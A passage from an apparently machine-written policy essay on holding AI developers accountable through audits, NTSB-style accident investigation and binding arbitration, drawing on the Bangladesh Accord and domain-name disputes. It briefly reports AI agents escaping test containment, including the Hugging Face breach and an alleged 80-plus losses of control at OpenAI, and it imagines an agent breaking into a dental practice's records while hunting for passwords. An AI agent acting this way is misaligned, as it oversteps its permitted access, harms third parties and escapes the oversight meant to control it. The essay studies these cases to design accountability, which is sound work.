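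Deficiency rates at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose sharply after 2020 and then fell. Thomson Reuters reported the figures in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
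| Deficient audits, Big Four | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms did much worse in 2025, with deficiency rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, down from more than 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB mostly picks audits that look risky, so these figures probably overstate how common deficiencies are overall.

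CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that the firms' inspection results improved so much in 2025 by chance at 1 in 14,000. It concludes that the audits, the inspection methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed.

Changes at the regulator, the PCAOB, may explain some of the improvement in inspection results. Its chair was forced out in July 2025, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the latest results came from a mostly new board and inspection programme. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, while penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Other countries' regulators didn't see a similar improvement.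 Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly, from 34% to 35%, in an international survey that includes the PCAOB.

But the Big Four's rate had already begun to fall in 2024, under the previous chair, so part of the improvement may be real. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) credits firms with fixing problems that earlier inspections had found. The Center represents the auditing profession, so it has an interest in that explanation. The paper also correctly cautions that inspection findings don't measure a firm's overall quality, which makes the fall weaker evidence that audits improved.

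Better evidence comes from comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Some foreign governments blocked its inspections, even though companies in those countries sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

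Inspection therefore seems to help even when the client pays. These studies don't show whether having someone else pay would help more, because American companies have continued to pay their auditors throughout. If the PCAOB has become more lenient, auditors may again give more weight to their clients' wishes, and lower deficiency rates would hide the change.

### What a second check could show about AI

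In Gujarat, a second team with the right equipment could measure the dust in a chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Auditing accounts takes more judgment, but accountants share written standards and have a rough idea of how large an error must be to matter. AI auditors mostly lack both. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new certification, and that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

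Suppose two auditors study whether a model would secretly work against its developer, and one calls the risk low while the other calls it moderate. Both may be honest but have used different tests. A regulator couldn't fairly punish either, so the second opinion does little to raise *q*. Paying auditors to agree might do harm, because an auditor with a surprising finding would have a reason to leave it out.

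Random assignment also works better when there are many auditors and they can learn the job quickly. More than 30 firms audited the plants in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and a visit took about a day. Only a few groups can assess a frontier developer, and they may need months to understand it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

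An AI auditor can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Accenture could lose fees from Anthropic. Donors fund METR, but it could still lose access, which is also part of *B*. Changing who pays would help with Accenture's problem, but METR's would remain unless the developer also gave up the power to choose its auditor.

Paying for the audits shouldn't be hard. Brundage and colleagues suggest alternatives to payment by the developer, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund that a regulator administers. If a dozen developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the fund would need $12 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work might add about $2.4 million, and the largest developers could easily afford their share. Giving someone the authority to assign the auditors would be harder.

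As with the compliance audits in Illinois, the difficulty of measuring safety matters less when the auditor is checking a narrow factual claim. Two competent auditors with the same access should agree on whether:

- the developer ran the tests it had promised before releasing a model;
- customers are using the same version of the model that the developer tested;
- monitoring was switched on while experimental agents were running;
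- the test environment had a connection to the internet.

A regulator could assign an auditor to check claims like these, then send a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the first one's checks. Suppose a developer says it monitored every run of its experimental agents, but it actually missed 5% of them. An auditor who examines 200 random runs is almost certain to find at least one unmonitored run. If the developer missed only 1%, the chance is still about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

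This works only if the auditor samples from a complete list of runs. A developer could leave an embarrassing run out, and a second auditor using the same list would miss it too. The engineering colleges in Gujarat didn't have this problem because they measured the pollution themselves. AI auditors would need something similar, such as records of computing use to compare with the list. Unannounced checks would also help. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, which is why the repeat visits were unannounced.

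Narrow checks can't establish whether a model is safe enough to release, but they would cover much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach. An assigned auditor could have checked beforehand whether the test environment was really isolated and whether anyone was watching the agents.

Even an accurate report needs someone to act on it. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the pollution limits changed very little after accurate audits. A developer that risks only Illinois's small fines might respond similarly to an honest but unfavourable audit.

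## Accident investigation in aviation and cybersecurity

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers but can't make them follow its advice. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it couldn't demand evidence.

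### From notification to probable cause

An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain incidents even if nobody was hurt. The list in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* includes a fire in flight, the loss of more than half of certain cockpit displays, and more than $25,000 of damage to property other than the aircraft. An airline can usually tell straight away whether one of these has happened. Illinois, by contrast, will count an AI developer's loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

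The operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its internal documents about the accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB decides who can touch the wreckage and how to test the evidence. Its investigators can enter the site, question anyone who knows something relevant, and copy records of any date. If a company ignores a subpoena, the U.S. Code lets the NTSB go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The NTSB can publish a trade secret if it needs the information to support a key finding. The company gets at least ten days' notice and can comment, but it has no right to redact like the ones AI developers negotiate with their evaluators.

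These powers can't recover records that nobody kept. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. All 177 people on board survived. The cockpit voice recorder stored only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing couldn't find any record of its workers removing and refitting the panel at the factory. Even so, investigators concluded that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

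A developer that deletes its agents' transcripts would leave anyone investigating an AI incident without a record of what the agents did. Aviation reduces this problem with software standards that require documentation at every stage of development. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that these requirements have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, and calls for frontier developers to document their safety decisions too.

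After gathering the facts, NTSB specialists work out the sequence of events and draft a report. In major cases, the Board's five members vote in public on the probable cause. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. An AI developer might replace its models several times in that period, so an AI investigator would need to give some advice earlier, as the NTSB can. After a collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport killed 67 people in January 2025, the agency issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

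### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it brings in airlines, manufacturers and other organisations as "parties" to supply technical experts. *The Party System* (NTSB, 2025) explains that these experts help gather facts and check the factual reports. They can propose findings, but they don't take part in the analysis or write the final report. A party can't send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. It must also tell the NTSB what it learns from any internal review of the accident.

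Companies have good reason to take part, because their engineers find out early what failed and can fix other aircraft. But they can lose some of those benefits. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details about the door panel investigation. The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information the agency was producing and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing.

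The party system still lets a company that may have caused an accident help establish the facts, but excludes experts working for the victims' lawyers. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that the NTSB has fewer than 100 investigative staff for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, so it can hardly avoid relying on outside help. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process.

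A similar arrangement could suit AI, where the developer's engineers often understand a system best. Under rules like the NTSB's, OpenAI's engineers would have helped METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face breach, but METR and Redwood would have chosen the questions. Hugging Face could also have been a party and checked the factual account against its own records.

### What a court can hear

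Federal law prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. If a report could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would have strong reasons to dispute every sentence and keep their doubts to themselves. Under this rule, a Boeing engineer can suggest that a Boeing design was at fault without contributing to an official finding that the victims' lawyers will read to a jury.

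The protection covers the Board's report, which contains its conclusions, but not the investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit (eCFR, *Definitions*). Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the court struck out the Board's report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

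An engineer who admits a mistake may still hurt the company because the facts can reach a jury, so the bar alone can't produce candour. The NTSB also relies on subpoenas and interview rules. A witness can bring a lawyer, but the lawyer can't argue for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove one who tries.

The bar seems reasonable in aviation, though critics could fairly object that it protects companies. A jury may never learn that a neutral body of experts blamed the manufacturer, and the victims have to pay their own experts to reach the same conclusion. But those experts can work from the public factual reports, and claims over deaths are usually large enough to cover their fees. The bar also stops a manufacturer from using a report that blames a dead pilot.

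The bargain would be worse for many victims of AI incidents. A university library that lost a few thousand dollars couldn't afford an expert to interpret 1,300 transcripts. Facts are also harder to separate from conclusions. The command an agent ran is a fact, but its reason for running it may be a matter of judgment. An AI law could list the logs, transcripts and timeline as facts that victims can obtain and use, and bar only the investigators' opinion on the cause from damages suits. If the law copied the NTSB's wording, a state seeking an injunction, as California is doing against OpenAI, could argue that the bar didn't apply to it.

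### How many recommendations are adopted

The NTSB can't order a regulator, airline or manufacturer to adopt a recommendation (Airways, *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*), but it can judge their responses and publish its verdicts. NTSB (2019) reported that recipients acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations on average. In 2025, according to its annual report, it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, so 90% were acceptable. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives lower totals for the year, 67 and 9, but a similar share, 88%.

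Those percentages leave out recommendations that remain open, often for years. At the end of 2025, the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the responses to 197 recommendations it had made to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by new ones after another crash.

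Even a disaster that kills dozens of people may not lead to action. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Reagan National collision. Six months later, NTSB officials complained that many of the serious safety gaps remained and that Congress had left for its August recess without passing a final bill.

The NTSB's record is still better than that of AI evaluators. Casper and his co-authors found a documented and proportionate response to only 14% of the significant findings they reviewed. Part of the difference may be that nobody publicly lists AI developers' responses and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. Such a list would cost little to start and wouldn't require any power over developers.

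### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In a May 2021 executive order, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to review major cyber incidents. The department appointed federal officials and private experts to the board. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. The Biden administration later asked Congress to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't.

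Some members of the cyber board worked for companies with a stake in the results. The first deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a senior security executive at Google, and another member worked for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Members could step aside from a review, but an executive who didn't could help write the conclusions about a competitor or a customer. In an NTSB investigation, by contrast, Boeing's engineers can help investigate an accident but can't vote on its cause.

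The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was inadequate, and that it still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023, but corrected it in March 2024 after the board repeatedly asked about it.

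Microsoft probably cooperated because the federal government was both a victim of the intrusion and a major customer. In the earlier model, this gave Microsoft a high cost of refusal, *s*, even without a subpoena. An AI developer that sold little to the government might have cooperated less.

A month after the report, Microsoft expanded a security programme it had begun in November 2023 and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. The board doesn't deserve all the credit, because the programme predated its report, but the report made it much harder for Microsoft to treat the intrusion as bad luck.

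In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members had no fixed terms in law to protect them. The dismissals stopped the board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

The NTSB is also exposed to political pressure. Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the board kept working and adopted 1,436 investigative reports that year. Congress created the NTSB by statute and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, partly so that it could investigate regulators' mistakes. An AI investigator would be safer with a similar statute, and with some independence from the Department of Commerce if that department licensed the developers' verifiers.

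### Why airlines accept investigation

Airlines and manufacturers can't lawfully refuse an NTSB investigation, but they also have reasons to want one. A crash can kill hundreds of people and is too public to deny. The victims are often customers, and other customers may stay away until someone they trust explains the cause. A credible explanation is especially valuable to an airline that wasn't at fault.

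Companies also need permission to operate. The FAA grounded similar 737-9s the day after the Alaska Airlines accident. It had earlier grounded the whole 737 MAX family for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB can't ground aircraft, but a manufacturer that obstructed an NTSB investigation would struggle to persuade the FAA that its aircraft were safe.

These pressures are weaker for AI developers. Hugging Face noticed a break-in, but many victims of an AI agent might never learn whose agent it was. Some deaths linked to chatbots have become public, though they happen one at a time and developers can dispute the cause. Customers can leave, but they have less reason to when the victims are strangers. No American developer needs a licence to train a frontier model. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would give the government a power similar to the FAA's power to ground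 aircraft, so legislators could supply this pressure more easily than the others.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Proposals for AI incidents have so far concentrated on collecting information. In 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommended that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. The law exempts those reports from public records requests, but it doesn't give the office a team with the NTSB's powers.

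The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which is still in committee, would go further by letting the government send in a licensed verifier after an incident. But the verifier would mainly judge the developer's precautions, and the bill doesn't create a permanent body to tell the victims and the rest of the industry what happened.

A permanent investigator would have plenty of work if it could also study near misses. The airline industry learned the value of studying them in 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

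Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

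Several proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal protection for outside researchers who report flaws in AI models in good faith. LawAI's proposal to protect companies that report incidents and near misses is closer to the aviation model, but neither proposal would itself create an investigator.

Copying the waiver could be too generous. A pilot who reports one mistake is different from a company that loses control of its agents more than 80 times, as California says OpenAI admitted doing. If every report brought immunity, a developer could keep reporting escapes instead of building a better test environment. A law could instead stop regulators from using a promptly filed report as evidence against the developer, but let them investigate repeated failures and punish any the developer hid. Developers would then have a reason to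 report the first escape, before their agents reached anyone else's computers.

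## Binding arbitration in garment factories and internet domain names

An arbitrator can make a company pay for accident damage if the company has agreed to arbitrate, whereas an accident investigator can only explain what went wrong. Companies rarely agree to arbitrate for the benefit of strangers, but there are two well-known exceptions. Clothing brands made a binding safety agreement with trade unions after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh, and everyone who registers a .com address accepts a procedure for trademark complaints.

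### From Rana Plaza to a contract

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. A bank and several shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but thousands of garment workers went in despite safety concerns. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 of them, according to *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility*. Nearly all the Western brands that bought from these factories already had safety standards and had their own staff or outside firms check suppliers, as Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) points out.

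Unions had proposed a binding agreement before the collapse, but only two companies had signed it, and Gap had refused to be legally bound. The deaths made refusal much more embarrassing. About 40 brands signed a new agreement soon afterwards, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now runs the programme.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a steering committee with up to three members from the brands, three from the unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee hired a safety inspector who couldn't also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee couldn't interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

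The inspector had to report on a factory to its managers, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish the report within six. The public could therefore learn that a factory had locked fire exits, but not which brands bought from it, because the Accord kept that confidential.

Brands had to make their suppliers finish repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier refused, the brands it supplied had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Brands also had to negotiate terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, for example by paying higher prices or lending them money. Otherwise, a brand could have demanded a new sprinkler system while also demanding a lower price for shirts.

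A union that thought a brand had broken these promises could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The workers had no contract with the brands, but the unions did, so the unions could bring claims on the workers' behalf.

### Two cases in The Hague

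Lawyers quickly noticed gaps in the arbitration clause. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that arbitration was available only as an appeal, so arbitrators might be limited to reviewing the committee's errors. It guessed that the parties would manage despite the gaps, which is roughly what happened.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitrations against two brands in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and had failed to make the repairs affordable. The steering committee had investigated both complaints but couldn't agree on either. In one, all three union representatives found that the complaint had merit and all three brand representatives found that it didn't.

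The brands argued that the committee had therefore made no decision, so there was nothing to appeal. If that argument had succeeded, brand representatives could have blocked any arbitration by voting together. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records why the three arbitrators rejected the argument. The Accord didn't specify what a decision had to contain, and a 21-day deadline suggested that it could be fairly informal. The committee had also investigated thoroughly and recorded the outcome in writing.

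Both brands also complained that the arbitration clause was too flawed to work, but they agreed to arbitrate these disputes under standard UN rules. A more hostile company might have spent a year in court contesting the clause. The 2018 version of the Accord reduced the uncertainty by naming The Hague as the legal seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body based there, as administrator.

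The unions wanted the brands to put repair costs into escrow and give workers hazard pay. The arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the Accord, because both settled before a hearing planned for March 2018. The first settled in December 2017 and the second, for $2.3 million, in January 2018, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). IndustriALL reported that the second settlement covered more than 150 factories and the two together well over 200. The second settlement therefore provided at most about $15,000 a factory, which might pay for fire doors but would cover little of the cost of strengthening a building. The factories presumably had other customers who could contribute.

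The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) confirms that both brands had met their obligations under the settlements by June 2018. The arbitrators published some documents but kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers couldn't punish either company. Other brands did learn that the unions would bring a case and that deadlock on the committee wouldn't protect them. But each case took over a year to settle, and the unions relied on free work by a large law firm, which few victims of an AI incident could count on.

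### What the rival programme can prove

Factories had fixed 85% of the hazards found in the Accord's first inspections by the end of May 2018, and 91% by September 2020, according to Fair Wear's *Update on Bangladesh Accord for Building and Fire Safety* (2020). The RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in 2020. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had verified repairs for 81% of about 156,000 findings at 1,773 factories by the end of June 2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a decline, because the programme revised its counting method in January.

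The figures behind the average also vary widely. Inspectors had verified only 13% of the repairs needed on boilers, although factories reported that 73% were finished. Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so much of that gap may be a backlog of inspections.

A group of mainly North American companies, including Gap and Walmart, set up a rival programme in 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and dropped unsafe ones, but the companies controlled it, and unions couldn't take a member to arbitration. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which supported the Accord, Walmart said workers could report a breach to the companies, which would then act on it.

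The Alliance put its repair rate at 93% in its final report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) summarises. The Alliance had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress. The Accord had made 133 factories ineligible to supply its brands by about 2019, according to Just Style.

The 93% repair rate without union enforcement and the 85% rate with it may not measure the same thing. Suppose a programme finds 1,000 hazards and factories fix 850. If it then drops factories with 86 of the unfixed hazards and stops counting those hazards, its rate rises from 85% to 93% without another repair. The programmes also overlapped. In early 2016, 274 factories supplied brands in both programmes, and the Alliance had inspected them, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016). Both programmes may have contributed to repairs at those factories.

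Brands were not randomly assigned to the Accord or the Alliance, although *Creating Representation through Industrial Democracy versus CSR* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2023) calls the two programmes a natural experiment. Companies that feared lawsuits could choose the Alliance, and they may have differed from Accord members in other ways, such as how much they bought from each factory. Alliance members also knew that journalists and campaigners would compare them with the Accord, so the Accord's binding terms may have improved the Alliance's results too.

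The comparison shows that companies can get many hazards fixed without giving unions a right to arbitration, at least when they are willing to stop buying from unsafe factories. It can't show how much that right added. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord's success to a combination of features, including binding terms, real power for worker representatives and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. This explanation is plausible, but the Alliance also dropped suppliers, so the threat of lost orders may explain much of the success of both programmes.

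The right to arbitration may matter more once public attention fades. Reinecke and Donaghey argued in an earlier paper that company-run programmes can solve problems quickly, but that lasting institutions require a formal role for workers. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord continued and expanded to Pakistan. By September 2026, the two countries' programmes had 300 member brands, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

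Brands still have to renew their consent. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and its organisers were preparing talks on a new one in the autumn. Hugo Boss declined to renew its membership of the Pakistan programme in 2026. After months of union pressure, the company agreed to return in January 2027 (Textalks, *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026).

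Factory owners never signed the Accord. Smart Jeans, a manufacturer that the Accord had cut off, nearly ended it by obtaining a court order in Bangladesh against the inspection programme. The brands and unions kept the inspections going only by agreeing to hand them to the RMG Sustainability Council. The council's chief safety officer is supposed to have the same independence as before, but its board includes owners of the factories it inspects.

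### Following a domain-name complaint

Domain names raise a narrower problem. A fraudster might register an address one letter away from a bank's and use it to collect passwords. In the 1990s, the bank would have had to sue, perhaps in a foreign country and against someone who had registered under a false name.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999. It requires every company that sells .com addresses, and those with many other endings, to include the policy in its contracts. Buyers can't negotiate the clause away or find a .com seller that doesn't use it. The bank has no contract with the fraudster, but it can still use the procedure:

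1. The bank chooses a provider that ICANN has approved and files a complaint. The largest provider, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), charges $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five addresses.
2. The registrar, the company that sold the address, locks it so that the holder can't transfer it to someone else.
3. The holder has 20 days to respond.
4. The provider appoints one panellist, or three if either side asks for them. The panel normally has 14 days to decide, without a hearing.
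5. The bank must show that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.
6. If the bank wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then transfers or cancels the address, unless the holder shows that it has filed a suit in an appropriate court.

The panel can't award damages, so a customer whose money the fraudster stole gets nothing from it. But the bank gets the address back without finding the fraudster or asking a court to enforce the panel's decision.

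Trademark owners use the procedure a lot. WIPO received 6,192 cases in 2023, 6,168 in 2024 and a record 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These totals include some cases under similar policies for national addresses, such as those ending in .fr. Panels at WIPO and the second large provider, Forum, issued 8,236 decisions in 2025, eight fewer than the year before. Complainants have recently won around 95% of the cases that WIPO's panels decided.

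### Choosing a friendly provider

The complainant chooses the provider, so providers have a commercial reason to please trademark owners. In *Fair.com?* (2001), Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found that complainants won about 82% of early cases at WIPO and 83% at Forum's predecessor, but only 63% at a smaller provider, eResolution. Complainants mostly avoided eResolution, which closed that year.

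Geist also found that complainants won about 83% of cases with one panellist and 60% of those with three. Providers choose single panellists, while each side helps choose a panel of three. However, holders who pay for a larger panel probably have better cases than those who never reply, so some of the difference would exist even if every panellist were neutral.

For the same reason, a 95% success rate doesn't prove bias. Many holders are obvious fraudsters who don't defend themselves, and the fee discourages weak complaints. Complainants now have less choice between providers than critics such as Geist might suggest, because WIPO handles most cases. The other four providers still issued about 44% of decisions in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. ICANN could remove the incentive by assigning providers at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with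 auditors.

### Why one system is busy and the other quiet

The unions brought two arbitrations in the first Accord's five years, while domain-name panels decide more than 150 cases a week. Trademark owners value the UDRP because they can use it often and cheaply, whereas unions value the Accord's arbitration clause mainly because brands know the unions might use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brand could save $1 million by letting its suppliers skip repairs, and that losing an arbitration would cost it $2 million. If the brand thinks the chance of a successful case is 60%, its expected loss is $1.2 million, so it pays for the repairs and the unions have no reason to file. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, its expected loss is $400,000, so it skips the repairs, and usually nobody files then either. A small number of cases can therefore mean either that the threat of arbitration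 deters brands or that brands don't believe it.

The Accord's record suggests some of both. Brands got most of the hazards fixed, but 15% of the original ones remained after five years, and the unions can't have thought only two brands were ever at fault. For each case, the unions had to investigate dozens of factories and work out what one brand among several should have done. A domain-name panellist usually needs only the address, the website and a trademark certificate.

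The remedies also differ. A registrar can transfer a domain name in minutes at almost no cost to itself. Repairing a factory is harder, and if a brand had refused to pay an award, the unions would have had to go to court again. Cheap filing explains much of the UDRP's popularity, since the non-binding dispute bodies for online platforms receive even more complaints than WIPO. But UDRP decisions lead to action because the registrar carries them out.

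### One AI incident under both designs

Suppose a software company rents an AI agent from a developer and runs it on a cloud provider's computers. While looking for passwords it needs for a task, the agent breaks into a dental practice's booking system and corrupts its records. The practice spends $40,000 restoring them. It has no contract with the software company, the developer or the cloud provider.

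LawAI notes that a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, also announced a serious failure to contain agents in the summer of 2026, so the problem isn't limited to developers.

| | Design based on the Accord | Design based on the UDRP |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Developers, in a contract with groups that represent likely victims | Everyone who runs an agent, as a condition of renting computers |
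| Who brings the claim | One of those groups | The dental practice |
| Where the evidence comes from | An independent inspector's reports and documents that arbitrators order the developer to produce | The practice's own records and logs that the cloud provider has to release |
| What happens automatically | Nothing; a court enforces the award | The cloud provider disconnects the agent and pays the practice from a deposit, unless the software company sues |

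Under the Accord's design, the dental practice would first need a group to represent it. Garment workers had unions, but people whose computers an AI agent might attack have little in common and may not know of each other. Trade associations, consumer groups or the victims' insurers could represent them. A group wouldn't start a long arbitration over $40,000, but it might if the same fault had hit 200 practices and caused $8 million in losses.

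This design is better at getting evidence. The practice's records might show only that the attack came from a particular cloud provider. The software company knows what it told the agent to do, and the developer may hold a transcript of the agent's reasoning. An inspector could read all of this before any dispute began, and arbitrators could order the developer to hand over more. The inspector could also make the developer fix the fault before it hurt anyone else, which a payment to one dentist wouldn't do.

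The UDRP's design would suit a single practice better, because the practice could file a form, pay a modest fee and get a decision in about two months. But a panellist who sees only what each side chooses to send couldn't reliably tell whether the agent caused the damage. The rules would have to require the software company and the developer to keep their logs and release the relevant ones. If either failed to, the panellist could assume that the missing logs supported the practice's claim.

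Payment is also harder to automate than transferring a domain name. Disconnecting the agent would stop further damage but wouldn't restore the dentist's records. A deposit could cover small claims. But if the agent had damaged records at 200 practices, the deposit would have to be $8 million, which is more than most software companies could leave with their cloud provider, so an insurer or a shared fund would have to guarantee payment.

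A domain name normally has one holder, but this incident involves at least two companies that could blame each other. The software company might argue that the model was defective, while the developer might argue that the instructions were reckless. The practice shouldn't have to wait for them to settle that dispute. The rules could make the software company pay first and let it recover the money from the developer under their contract.

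Wrongful complaints against AI agents would do more harm than those over domain names. A competitor could falsely claim that an agent had attacked its systems to get the agent disconnected, and a hospital might depend on that agent. It would be safer to allow disconnection before a decision only when there is strong evidence that the agent is still causing damage.

### Who could make developers agree

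ICANN can impose its policy because every .com address comes from one registry. Cloud providers have less control, because a customer that disliked an arbitration clause could move to a competitor, and Google, Meta and xAI run models in their own data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in the developers that rent their computers, and would probably not want to be the first to impose such a clause on them. Cloud providers are better placed to carry out an arbitrator's decisions than to make developers agree to arbitration.

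Insurers could require a policyholder to arbitrate with anyone its agents harm. This would reduce legal costs, which insurers usually pay, but it would also bring in claims from people who would never have gone to court. An insurer won't ask for arbitration if it expects the extra claims to cost more than it saves in legal costs. The largest developers could also go without insurance. Both objections would be weaker if the government made insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes, and required every policy to include an offer to arbitrate.

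A state could also offer developers something in return for agreeing to arbitrate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who choose private certification should be shielded from liability when customers misuse their models. A state could limit that protection to developers that agree to arbitrate with victims. The victims would lose some of their right to sue but gain a cheaper way to be paid. This would be a good bargain for the dentist, but not for somebody with serious injuries unless arbitrators could award large sums.

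A state could also require developers to accept arbitration. New York has done this with car makers since the 1980s. The buyer of a seriously defective new car can choose arbitration, and the manufacturer has to take part. The state's highest court upheld the scheme in 1990, partly because the right to a jury trial didn't apply to the remedy, which was a refund or replacement. A law that sent claims for damages to arbitration might face a harder challenge from developers. It would be easier to defend if it covered only small claims or let a developer ask a court for a new hearing.

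### How far the proposals have got

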